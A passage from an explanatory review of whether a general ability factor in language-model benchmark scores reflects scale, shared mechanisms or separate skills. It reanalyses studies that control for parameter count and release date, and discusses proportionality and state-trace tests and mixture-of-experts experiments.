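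Mutualism also makes loadings harder to interpret. In another simulation, one skill had the highest loading both when it strongly supported all the others and when all the others strongly supported it. The high loading of mathematics in Ilić and Gignac's study therefore does not show that better mathematics would improve other abilities, since mathematics could equally be benefiting from all of them.

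### Objections to mutualism

Before his work on language models, Gignac argued that the general factor in people is stable from about the age of three. If mutual support between skills created the factor, correlations should be weaker in young children and rise gradually. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a rebuttal that disputes his main premise. Also, in the 2006 simulations, slightly stronger coupling made the general factor peak before average ability began to climb, which suggests that the rise need not be gradual.

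Another objection is that the model has too many free parameters. Twelve skills have 132 possible couplings but only 66 correlations from which to estimate them. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that experiments could determine some couplings, that many could be zero, and that a definite mechanism is preferable to an unexplained general factor.

A more serious difficulty for language models is how much the skills would have to support each other. If twelve skills had independent limits and equal couplings, a mean correlation of 0.73 would require a coupling of about 0.074. Because each skill would receive support from eleven others, even this small coupling means that about 81% of the average skill level at equilibrium would come from other skills, and only 19% from the skill's own limit. Skills would grow without bound if the coupling reached 1/11, or about 0.091.

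Skills need to support each other much less if scale also contributes. If scale already makes their limits correlate at 0.59, a coupling of 0.022 is enough to raise the correlation between skills to 0.73, and only about a quarter of the average skill level comes from support. Mutualism is therefore more plausible as an addition to scale than as a replacement for it.

Van der Maas and colleagues say the best way to refute their model would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with the general factor. Training loss comes close for some groups of benchmarks. But loss sums up performance on many skills, so it would track the general factor even if mutual support among skills had produced that factor.

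### Predictions for models of equal scale

Sampling, bottlenecks and mutualism can occur together. Van der Maas and colleagues think that all three may contribute to human intelligence, along with central processes, and propose a network model that combines them. A language model could similarly have some shared circuits, a few bottlenecks and skills that speed up the learning of others, while scale improves all of these.

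The next table adds scale to each account. The first three rows use the scale effect from the earlier worked example, and the last row repeats the bottleneck example, so the figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

| Account | Correlation across all models | Correlation at equal scale |
|---|---|---|
| Separate circuits | 0.59 | 0 |
| Tests share half their elements | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Two skills with a coupling of 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
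| Shared bottleneck | 0.84 | 0.80 among small models, 0.05 among large ones |

A positive correlation that remains after removing the effect of scale could therefore come from overlapping components, a bottleneck, skills that support each other, a unified mechanism or differences in training data.

A residual correlation near zero would be more informative, but only if the scores were precise and models of equal scale still differed in their underlying skills. If half of the remaining variance in each score were random error, tests that shared half their elements would correlate at 0.25 instead of 0.50. Competition for a fixed number of circuits could lower the correlation further.

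When correlations appear during training could help distinguish sampling from mutualism. If tests share a fixed set of elements, the overlap should produce correlations as soon as models begin to differ in those elements. Under mutualism with independent limits, skills start out uncorrelated and become correlated as they support one another. Researchers could look for this rise by comparing saved copies of many models of the same size at the same points in training. They would need early copies, because strong coupling between skills could complete the rise before average scores had improved much.

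## What remains of the general factor when scale is held fixed

If scale were all that benchmark scores had in common, the general factor would disappear among models of equal scale. Public models are rarely equal in scale, so researchers have mostly estimated the score expected from a model's size or release date, subtracted it from the actual score, and checked whether the remainders still correlate across tests. In three such analyses, the general factor became weaker but did not disappear. The reason it remained is harder to determine, because neither size nor release date is a good measure of scale.

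### Removing parameter count

In the largest of these analyses, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns used 4,395 models from the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped accepting new models in March 2025. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The 19 tests came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when the collection was released. All are multiple-choice, and they include recognizing sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas, and identifying the shape that a piece of drawing code produces.

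For each test, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of parameter count, starting from the score a model would get by guessing. The curve accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the test. A model's residual is the gap between its score and the curve, which is how much better or worse it did than expected for its size.

The mean rank correlation between tests fell from 0.64 in the original scores, where every pair was positively correlated, to 0.48 in the residuals, where a few pairs had slightly negative correlations. The first eigenvalue, which measures the variance along the largest component in units of one test's variance, fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% of the total variance across the 19 tests to about 49%.

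Three quarters of the average correlation therefore remained. Kearns also left out one test at a time, fitted a prediction rule to the lowest 80% of scores on that test, and used the rule to predict the rest. A rule based on parameter count alone had a mean squared error of 3.56. Two rules based on the other 18 tests had errors of 1.47 and 1.16, and both were more accurate than the parameter-count rule on all 19 tests. One of these two rules also used parameter count. A model's other scores thus contain information that its parameter count does not.

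### Whether the factor is an illusion

Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a proxy for scale. An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance, and parameter count accounted for 47.4% of the variance in the models' scores on that factor. Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities model", in which parameter count helps to predict the factors. Its three main factors carried 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, which Kearns takes to show that the dominant factor is illusory.

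However, the structured model adds parameter count to the ordinary model and also transforms the scores to straighten their S-shaped relationship with size. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformation but without parameter count, which shows how much each change matters.

| Scores | Parameter count included | Largest shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
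| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor had already broken up before parameter count was added to the model, so the transformation was responsible. Zhu first attributed the fall from 72% to 41% to correcting for scale, but later acknowledged that this was a mistake.

The transformation stretches differences near the guessing level and near the maximum. On a test with five options, where guessing gives 20%, a rise from 21% to 22% counts for more than a rise from 60% to 70%. Chance differences between weak models can therefore become large, which might be one reason why Kearns found that the dominant factor split. Allowing for S-shaped curves does not always cause such a split, since a similar transformation of Zhu's data raised the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 91.8%.

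The measures of fit also do not show that model size is all the tests have in common. Among the statistical models fitted to transformed scores, the one without parameter count reproduced the correlations slightly better. The one with parameter count did better on two criteria that balance the likelihood of the data against the number of quantities to estimate. This shows that size helps predict what AI models can do, which neither side disputes.

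Several large factors can also hide a general one. Suppose twelve tests fall into three groups of four, each test has a loading of 0.9 on its group's factor, and the three factors correlate at 0.7. Each factor then accounts for a third of the common variance, so none looks dominant. But two tests from different groups still correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57, and the first principal component of the twelve tests accounts for 66% of the total variance. One could describe the same data with a general factor that acts through three narrower ones, a structure that Hardy and colleagues include among their six candidates.

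Kearns's models allow the factors to correlate, so their shares of 41%, 36% and 14% do not rule out a general factor behind them. The mean residual correlation of 0.48, which Kearns describes as a moderately positive manifold, is more informative. It suggests that parameter count explains a substantial part of the general factor but leaves a substantial part unexplained.

### What an imperfect proxy leaves behind

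Scale could still explain what remains of the general factor after controlling for parameter count. Parameter count is only a proxy for scale, so controlling for it removes only some of scale's effect, and a short calculation shows how much would remain.

Let *s* be a common cause, and suppose that every test correlates with it at √*r*, so that any two tests correlate at *r*. A proxy captures a share *L* of the variance of *s* and has no other connection with the scores. If every score has variance 1, removing the proxy takes *Lr* from the covariance of two tests and *Lr* from the variance of each. The residuals then correlate at

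r′ = r(1 − L) / (1 − Lr).

The next table starts from Kearns's mean correlation of 0.64.

| Share of the common cause that the proxy captures (*L*) | Correlation between residuals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 |

Even a proxy that captured 90% of the common cause would leave a residual correlation of 0.15, which would be easy to detect in thousands of models. Any realistic proxy should therefore leave a positive correlation, whether or not scale is the only common cause.

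With equal loadings, holding parameter count fixed lowers the correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48 if parameter count captures about 48% of the common cause. Kearns's ordinary factor analysis found nearly the same share by a different method, with parameter count accounting for 47.4% of the variance in the dominant factor. Both results mean that roughly half of what the tests have in common is associated with parameter count.

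Training data could be the other half. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so its logarithm is roughly a constant plus the logarithms of those two quantities. If the two logarithms varied equally and independently across models, parameter count would explain half the variance in the logarithm of compute. The residual correlation would then be 0.47, close to what Kearns found, even if compute were the only common cause.

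That result assumes that the two logarithms are independent. If they correlated at 0.5, because developers tended to train larger models on more text, parameter count would capture 75% of the variance. The residual correlation should then be 0.31, and something besides compute would have to explain the difference from 0.48. Better training text could explain it, because it might strengthen many separate circuits in some models but not in others of the same size.

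The common cause could equally well be the quality of a single internal process that improves with size but also depends on how well the developer trained the model.

Parameter count accounted for about 29% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, so the formula also gives a rough prediction for their sample that holding it fixed would lower the mean correlation only from 0.73 to about 0.66. A general factor that strong would be compatible with either account, for the same reasons.

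### Release date as a substitute for scale

Developers have not published parameter counts for most of the leading recent models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. For the 96 configurations with complete scores, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals.

In the linear model, controlling for release date subtracts b_i b_jσ² from the covariance of tests *i* and *j*, where σ² is the variance of release dates and b_j is now the rise in the score on test *j* per unit of time. If the general factor were only a trend over time, its loadings would be proportional to these slopes and it would disappear, whereas its share of the variance would stay the same if it had nothing to do with time.

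The result fell between these extremes. The first factor's share of common variance dropped 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu repeatedly resampled the 96 configurations to estimate the uncertainty, which gave a 95% interval of −5.3 to +32.7 points for the drop. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight rise in the first factor's share to a fall of almost half.

Before the analysis, Zhu predicted a drop of at least 15 points. The estimate was just below that, and Zhu reported that the prediction had failed. The threshold has little meaning, however, because Zhu based it on the mistaken reading of Kearns. Other versions of the analysis gave different drops.

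| Sample | Adjustment | Drop in the first factor's share |
|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations | Release date | 14.9 points |
| 89 distinct base models | Release date | 24.1 points |
| 58 models with known training compute | Release date | 16.5 points |
| The same 58 models | Release date and compute | 9.3 points |

The sample that counts each model once is easier to interpret, because the 96 configurations include some models several times, at different settings for how much reasoning they do before answering. Two settings of one model have the same release date and training, so adjusting for date does not remove any difference between them. If extra reasoning improves scores on most tests, it is another common cause, one that comes from computation during testing rather than training. Zhu planned to examine reasoning effort as a second kind of scale but did not run that check. In the sample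 of distinct models, the adjustment lowers the first factor's share by 24.1 points, from 90.2% to about 66%.

Adjusting for compute as well as date made the drop smaller, which looks odd in the last row of the table. Zhu suggests that later models are also larger, so the two predictors divide the variance they have in common. The measure itself may be part of the explanation, because the first factor's share of common variance can rise even when the factor becomes weaker. In Zhu's main sample, the three factors carried 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 units of common variance before the adjustment. If an adjustment took 2 units from the first factor and 1 from the second, the first would lose about a quarter of its variance, but its share would rise from 74.5% to about 78%.

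A mean correlation, like the one Kearns reports, does not have this defect. In these data, a linear fit on release date accounted for 47.7% of the variance in the models' scores on the first factor, and the mean rank correlation between tests was 0.79. If the tests share a single common cause and load on it equally, the proxy formula implies that removing release date should lower that correlation to about 0.66.

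The conclusion that a general factor remains after adjusting for scale is more secure than the exact size of the drop. Parallel analysis still retained one factor in Zhu's data after the adjustment. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, two of the three pairs of factors correlated at 0.67 and 0.72, much as in the example of a general factor behind narrower ones.

### How an adjustment can remove too little or too much

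Adjusting for release date is a crude way to hold scale fixed. Models released at nearly the same time can differ widely in scale, as Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 405B do, and this difference remains in the residuals. Zhu's adjustment also removes only a straight-line trend, so the residuals still reflect any acceleration or slowdown in progress.

The opposite error is to remove real differences in ability. Suppose researchers discover a training method that makes every later model much better at checking its own reasoning, and this raises scores on all the tests. A regression on release date would treat most of this improvement as part of the trend and subtract it, even though the analysis is meant to detect this kind of shared internal ability.

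The proxy formula also illustrates this error. Let *s* now be the quality of a unified mechanism that is the only reason the tests correlate, and suppose that release date accounts for 80% of its variance because the mechanism improves from year to year. Adjusting for date would lower the mean correlation from 0.79 to 0.43. Someone who treated date as a measure of scale might conclude that scale explained almost half of the correlation, when in this example the mechanism explains all of it.

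Zhu describes the adjustment as a way to find what the benchmarks measure beyond what the date alone predicts. The component that changes with date includes real progress in data, algorithms and the training that follows the initial text prediction. These are hard to separate from compute because all of them have improved together. If training methods improve as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate, a date adjustment could remove more of the effect of methods than of scale.

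Parameter count can cause the same problem, though probably to a lesser degree. A developer with the money to train a large model can often afford better data and more skilled researchers. Adjusting for size would then remove some of the effect of these advantages along with the effect of size.

A proxy for scale may leave some variation due to scale in the residuals while also removing some due to an internal ability. The residual correlation is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much of the general factor is not explained by scale.

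### Changes in the factor over time

Krakauer also removed a linear time trend from the scores of 19 models on five tests. The trend accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in the individual tests. After its removal, all ten correlations between pairs of tests were still positive, with a mean of 0.71, and the first principal component's share of total variance fell from 90% to 77%. Parallel analysis retained only the first component.

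Instead of adjusting for date, Krakauer compared models that came out at about the same time, using four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, the MATH competition problems, and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
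| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets these figures as the rise and fall of the general factor. On this reading, most developers in the second period built larger networks and trained them on more text, so all abilities improved together. The factor then weakened as developers began to specialise, for example in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

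The samples are too small to establish that pattern. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.98 under the usual assumptions, which includes the 0.73 of the following period. With four models, the interval around a correlation of 0.43 runs from about −0.91 to 0.98. Averaging the six correlations helps only a little, because they all come from the same few models.

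Small samples also inflate the first component's share. Four models can differ along at most three independent directions, so the largest must carry at least a third of the variance. Krakauer measured the effect of chance by shuffling the scores within each column, which destroys any real correlation between tests. With seven models and four tests, the first component still reached 64% of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty. Its share was also 64% in the last period, when there were only four models and Krakauer could not apply the shuffling test. Krakauer acknowledges that the apparent second factor in that period is only a descriptive observation.

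The first component did clearly exceed chance in the two middle periods. A real decline between them is possible, but it would not necessarily mean that developers had begun to specialise. Scores close to the maximum, or a narrower range of scale among the models, could also weaken the factor.

Krakauer regards the general factor among models of similar age as the study's strongest evidence against a purely statistical explanation. It counts against the idea that the tests are connected only because newer models are better at everything. It is much weaker evidence against scale as the explanation, because seven or eight models of similar age could easily differ enough in scale to produce a strong general factor.

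### Removing the factor itself

Krakauer removed the first principal component, rather than size or date, from the scores of the 19 models with five tests. Seven of the ten correlations that remained between tests were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor, in which greater capability in one area reduces capability in another.

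A negative mean is almost inevitable here, however. All five tests had nearly equal weights in the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46. Removing a component with equal weights is the same as subtracting each model's average standardised score, so its five residuals must add up to zero. A model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. If the residuals have equal variance *v* and average covariance *c*, the variance of their sum is

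5v + 20c = 0,

which gives c/v = −1/4. The average correlation is therefore −0.25 whatever the models are like inside, and Krakauer's figure of −0.24 is very close to it.

The variation around that average might still be informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, correlated at 0.59 after the removal, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Krakauer calls the first pair a reasoning group and the second an execution group. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80, and their correlation was also strongly negative in each of the two middle periods.

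Models that are strong on GSM8K also tend to be strong on GPQA Diamond. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, the two tests still had a positive correlation of 0.47, though this was the lowest of the ten pairs. The negative figure therefore does not mean that models good at school arithmetic are bad at science. It describes how a model's profile departs from its own overall level, and these departures make up only a tenth of the total variance in the scores.

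Removing the first component also can't separate the rival explanations, because it removes whatever the tests have in common, including scale, training methods and any unified mechanism. But removing a measure of scale leaves the other causes in place, at least in principle.

### What the second component reveals

Even if the first component stays ambiguous, the second may be a clue to how developers improve their models. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component was only just larger than expected from random data. Benchmarks that involve operating a computer or completing long office tasks had high positive weights on it. A test of video understanding, a test of visual reasoning about physics, and the hardest tier of the research-level FrontierMath problems had negative weights.

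The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and other work in which a model takes many steps on its own, and this focus had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI sees this as slight evidence for a contingent world, where developers have to work on each ability separately.

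The evidence is weak for reasons besides the component's borderline size. Epoch AI filled in each missing score using the five most similar models. Models from the same developer are often similar, so this could exaggerate the differences between developers. Principal component analysis also makes the second component uncorrelated with the first, so the second cannot be used to determine what produced the first. For example, Claude could have both a unified mechanism that helps with every test and specialised skills for using a computer.

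Other studies find a second component of a different kind. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, two components predicted held-out scores best, and the second separated benchmarks by subject without ranking models by overall strength. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examines 54 benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Agents depend on a harness, the software that passes them instructions and runs their commands. Across eight models in the same harness, the first component accounted for 73.7% of the variance. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, it accounted for 67.1%, and a second component, which appeared to reflect the harness, accounted for 10.1%.

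These percentages are imprecise because eight and 16 rows are very few for 54 benchmarks. Still, the comparison suggests that a second component may depend on what else varies in the sample, such as the developer, the subject of the tests or the testing software. Finding a second component does not settle whether the abilities behind the general factor are separate.

Later data confirm part of the pattern Epoch AI noticed. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares each Claude model's overall capability score with its separate scores for the two subjects. Most generations of Claude, including the most recent, did better at software engineering than their overall score would suggest. The weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their overall scores. Anthropic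 may have put more work into mathematics, or progress in other areas may have begun to carry over to it.

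## Whether parameters, data and compute improve all tasks in proportion

Correlations alone cannot distinguish a single mechanism from separate circuits, but the effects of parameters, data and compute might. As noted earlier, causes that act through a single mechanism must raise all the scores in the same proportions. Researchers can test this by changing one of the three at a time.

### The proportionality test

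The earlier model of a unified mechanism treated scale as a single quantity. Suppose instead that parameters and data each contribute to *m*, the quality of the mechanism. If a change in training raises *m* by *c* units, and each unit of *m* is worth d_j points on test *j*, then

effect on test *j* = c × d_j.

Each input has its own *c*, but d_j depends only on the test. The ratio of the effects on two tests is therefore d₁/d₂, whichever input the developer changes.

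For example, suppose that doubling the parameters raises *m* by 3 units and doubling the data raises it by 2. If each unit is worth two points on a knowledge test and one point on a reasoning test, the effects are as follows:

| Change | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Double the parameters | +6 | +3 |
| Double the data | +4 | +2 |

Both changes help knowledge twice as much as reasoning, so this table passes the test. The next one fails:

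| Change | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Double the parameters | +6 | +3 |
| Double the data | +2 | +4 |

Here, extra parameters help knowledge twice as much as reasoning, but extra data help knowledge half as much as reasoning. No values of *c* and d_j could produce these four numbers, so at least some of the effects must bypass *m*.

A table that passes has rank one, so every row is a multiple of every other row. With two inputs and two tests, the products of the two diagonals must be equal. In the passing table they are 6 × 2 and 4 × 3, both 12, while in the failing one they are 24 and 6. This is the same algebra as vanishing tetrads, applied to the effects of inputs instead of correlations. With *p* inputs and *q* tests there are (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) independent checks, so three inputs and twelve tests would give 22.

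The numbers of parameters and training tokens usually determine the amount of compute, but compute varies separately if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token or spends longer reasoning before it answers.

### Pathway models in twin research

Twin researchers use the same test to study how genes and environment influence a trait. Identical twins share almost all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers compare how closely twins of each kind resemble each other to estimate the effects of genes, of the environment that twins share, and of experiences that only one twin has.

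Researchers can fit two kinds of model to a questionnaire with several items. In an independent-pathway model, genes and environment affect the items directly, each with its own set of loadings. In a common-pathway model, they affect a single underlying trait, and only the trait affects the items. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations to be morally principled* explains that the common-pathway model requires the genetic and environmental loadings to be proportional across items. If the genetic loadings of three items are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the environmental ones could be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but not 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For language models, parameters and data take the place of genes and environment.

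Real traits can fail this test. *Using Bifactor Twin Modeling to Assess the Genetic and Environmental Dimensionality* compares the two kinds of model for ADHD symptoms in adults. The best independent-pathway model scored 0.961 on a fit index where 1 is perfect. The best common-pathway model scored 0.907, below the 0.95 threshold the researchers had set in advance for a strong fit.

Proportionality may fail because of just one test. In *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors*, De la Fuente, Londoño-Correa and Tucker-Drob (2025) check whether an outside influence affects each test in proportion to its loading on the factor, then look for the tests that depart most from this pattern. They also measure the size of the departures, because even trivial ones are statistically significant in a very large sample.

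One of their examples is a factor for genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease, based on three measures. Its estimated genetic correlation with educational attainment was −0.08, but this doubled to −0.16 when they allowed a direct link between education and one of the measures, the mother's history of the disease. A benchmark with its own direct link to training data could similarly distort an estimate of how data affect a general factor.

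*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2020) describes one version of the test that needs at least three tests and an estimate of how reliably each measures the factor. That estimate relies on assumptions such as independent measurement errors. A second version doesn't need this estimate, which could make it useful for benchmarks, because Hardy and colleagues found that some questions remained correlated under every factor structure they tried.

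### Floors, ceilings and curved responses

The proportionality test assumes that each unit of *m* always adds the same number of points. Benchmark scores don't rise that evenly, because scores on a hard test can stay at the level of guessing until models are fairly strong, as they did on four tests in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

Suppose a knowledge score rises by 5 points for every unit of *m*, while an arithmetic score stays at the level of guessing until *m* reaches 2 and then rises at the same rate. One developer starts with a model at *m* = 1 and adds parameters, which raises *m* to 2. Another starts with the same model and adds a lot of data, which raises *m* to 4.

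| Change | Knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters (*m* rises from 1 to 2) | +5 | 0 |
| Much more data (*m* rises from 1 to 4) | +15 | +10 |

This table fails the test even though a single mechanism produced every number in it. The second developer made a larger change, which is the only reason data seem to especially help arithmetic. Ceilings cause the same problem for high scores. Different thresholds along one underlying quantity could also explain why the factors in Kearns's analysis rise at different model sizes.

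Small changes from the same starting model reduce the problem, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight, but they are harder to distinguish from noise. Another solution is to match the changes by their effect on one score. If a certain increase in parameters and a certain increase in data each add 4 points to the knowledge score, they must have raised *m* by the same amount, so they must also raise the arithmetic score equally. This holds for curves of any shape, as long as the knowledge score is still rising.

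### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis, which the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, extends this matching to many models at once. Researchers plot the scores on two tests against each other, with one point for each model. If parameters *P* and data *D* act through one mediator, then

*m* = f(P, D), score₁ = g₁(m), score₂ = g₂(m).

As *m* changes, the point (g₁(m), g₂(m)) can move only along one curve. If both scores rise with *m*, the curve rises too. This holds whichever input a developer varied, and researchers don't need to know any of the three functions. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) describes the method as measuring the width of a bottleneck between inputs and scores.

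The next table applies both tests to three sets of effects, all measured from the same starting model. Each pair gives the change in knowledge, then the change in reasoning.

| Parameters | Data | Proportional? | Could lie on one rising curve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6, +3 | +4, +2 | Yes | Yes |
| +6, +3 | +2, +2 | No | Yes |
| +6, +3 | +2, +4 | No | No |

The middle row fails the proportionality test, but that might be because reasoning improves quickly at first and then more slowly. That pattern cannot explain the last row, where the model with more parameters is better at knowledge, and so should have the higher *m*, but is worse at reasoning.

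Ashby and Bamber point out that the method does not strictly require rising curves. If a score peaked at some intermediate value of the mediator, the plot would bend back on itself but still be a single curve. A unified mechanism does require rising curves, however, because by definition an improvement in it raises the scores on all the tests.

Noise makes reversals hard to detect. In the last row, the two models differ by only one point on reasoning. If their true scores were 33% and 34%, and each model answered its own random sample of questions, each sample would need about 18,000 questions for a one-point difference to be twice its standard error. Giving both models the same questions would usually reduce that number. A few points can also lie on a rising curve by chance, so a convincing pass requires many models with very different combinations of parameters and data.

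### Why a failure is more informative than a pass

Scores that clearly depart from a single curve are evidence against a single mediator, but scores that fit one do not show that a unified mechanism exists. In the quantization model, for example, arithmetic and history scores both rise with the number of skills learned, so they fall on a single curve even if the two tests share no skills.

A failure is therefore also a problem for the simplest version of the quantization model, in which every network learns the same skills in the same order. It would favour models in which circuits require different amounts of parameters and data. Facts might take up many parameters, for example, while a general rule might need few parameters but many examples. A failure would also be compatible with a shared reasoning process and a separate memory for facts.

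A failure also does not prove that a model contains separate systems. Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-trace analysis*, simulated a simple recurrent network, a small network that processes sequences one item at a time. Changing its learning rate produced several distinct curves, although psychologists generally regard such a network as a single system. Ashby and Bamber likewise stress that the method identifies how many quantities vary, not how many systems there are. A single process could vary in both speed and accuracy, and one task might depend more on speed than another.

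### Size and tuning across public models

Hardy and colleagues conducted the largest relevant analysis of public models. They estimated how their general factor and six benchmark-specific factors changed with the logarithm of parameter count, controlling for how contributors had tuned the models and for differences between contributors. If size affected scores only through the general factor, it would have no effect on the specific factors.

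The table also shows the effect of a chat template, a standard conversation format that usually indicates the model was trained to follow instructions. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how stable an estimate is across different samples of questions.

| Factor | Tenfold increase in parameters | Reliability | Chat template | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | +1.05 | 0.97 | −0.22 | 0.86 |
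| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | +0.52 | 0.57 | +0.08 | 0.19 |
| MATH (hardest competition problems) | +0.13 | 0.18 | +0.29 | 0.86 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | +0.07 | 0.20 | −0.66 | 0.44 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | +0.04 | 0.07 | −1.03 | 0.47 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 | +1.82 | 0.99 |

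(Effects are in units of each factor. Hardy and colleagues describe the effect of size on the MuSR factor as negative, but the estimate they list is slightly positive and very unreliable.)

Model size affects benchmark scores mostly through the general factor. The clear exception is MMLU-Pro, where larger models gain more than their general improvement would predict. This fits the earlier finding that size helps factual knowledge more than linguistic competence.

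The near-zero effects on the other specific factors are weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because researchers compute the general factor from whatever the benchmark scores have in common. If the scores vary together mainly because of model size, the general factor will capture size's effect and leave little for the specific factors, even if models used separate circuits for every benchmark.

Hardy and colleagues also fitted a single slope for size to the raw benchmark scores, and its reliability was only 0.53. Differences between benchmarks accounted for the most variation in slopes (30%), followed by differences between contributors (17%). However, they caution that 0.53 and 0.97 are not directly comparable. The 0.53 reflects how much the slope varies between kinds of model and benchmark, while the 0.97 is for a slope estimated after controlling for such differences. Unequal slopes would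 still be consistent with a single mechanism, since each test can have its own d_j.

Size and tuning clearly do not improve all tasks in proportion. Size has its largest effect on the general factor and almost none on the IFEval factor, whereas a chat template has its largest effect on the IFEval factor. This is unsurprising, because developers train models specifically to follow instructions. Contributors also choose which models to tune, so these are not experimental effects. Controlled comparisons of knowledge and reasoning are more relevant to the dispute.

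### Parameters and data at a fixed budget

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. If one mediator determines all scores, it will peak at some model size, and every score that rises with it will peak at the same size. Two skills with different optimal sizes are therefore evidence against a single mediator, even if the curves relating each score to the mediator have different shapes.

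Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) measured these optimal sizes in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, although they were not testing theories of the general factor. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. They then measured each model's loss on the correct answers to tests of knowledge and programming, using programming as a stand-in for reasoning.

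Models did best on knowledge tasks with more parameters than the usual optimum, which developers choose by overall loss, and did best on programming tasks with fewer parameters and more data. Roberts and colleagues formed this hypothesis on one set of tests and confirmed it on another, and the pattern appeared in every data set.

The mix of training text might have caused the difference. About 58% of the original text was rich in facts and 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues therefore trained more models at the smallest compute budget, varying the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%. Increasing the share of relevant text raised the optimal model size for both skills. But when they compared a given share of factual text with the same share of code, knowledge still needed more parameters than code did. They suggest that facts are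 harder to compress than code.

These experiments also show that a single mediator could pass the test by coincidence. The two skills had the same optimal model size when the training text contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual material, so someone who tried only that mixture would have found no evidence against a single mediator.

The evidence is strongest for small models, because Roberts and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with different mixtures at larger budgets. They also note that performance depends less on the exact balance of parameters and data as compute grows, so the difference may matter less in practice. Programming is also an imperfect proxy for reasoning, since it requires remembering the names of many functions.

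### Adding parameters without adding compute per token

Mixture-of-experts models let researchers vary the number of parameters separately from compute. Many of their layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but hardly changes the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for a given token. Widening the network increases both.

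*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared mixture-of-experts models with ordinary dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters memorised more of a phone book than a dense model with ten times as many parameters. But extra experts helped little with finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 50, where accuracy depended mainly on active parameters.

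They also proved a result that helps to explain the difference. A one-layer model below a certain width cannot determine whether two points are connected through exactly one intermediate point, however many experts it has. But a model can use experts almost as efficiently as any other parameters to memorise arbitrary examples.

Jelassi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary or mathematical text. Scores on world-knowledge questions depended on total parameters. Scores on mathematics and common sense depended more on active parameters, and mixture-of-experts models did worse on these tasks than dense models of the same total size.

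When the two types of model had equal loss, they did about equally well on reasoning, but the mixture-of-experts models scored higher on knowledge. This is difficult to reconcile with a single mediator, because if equal reasoning scores indicate equal *m*, knowledge scores should be equal too. The difference in knowledge scores is also evidence against loss being a sufficient statistic for every kind of task.

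In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, training loss kept falling and scores kept rising on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Scores on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K rose at first, but could fall once the model had too many experts. A single mechanism behind both scores could not by itself make one rise while the other fell.

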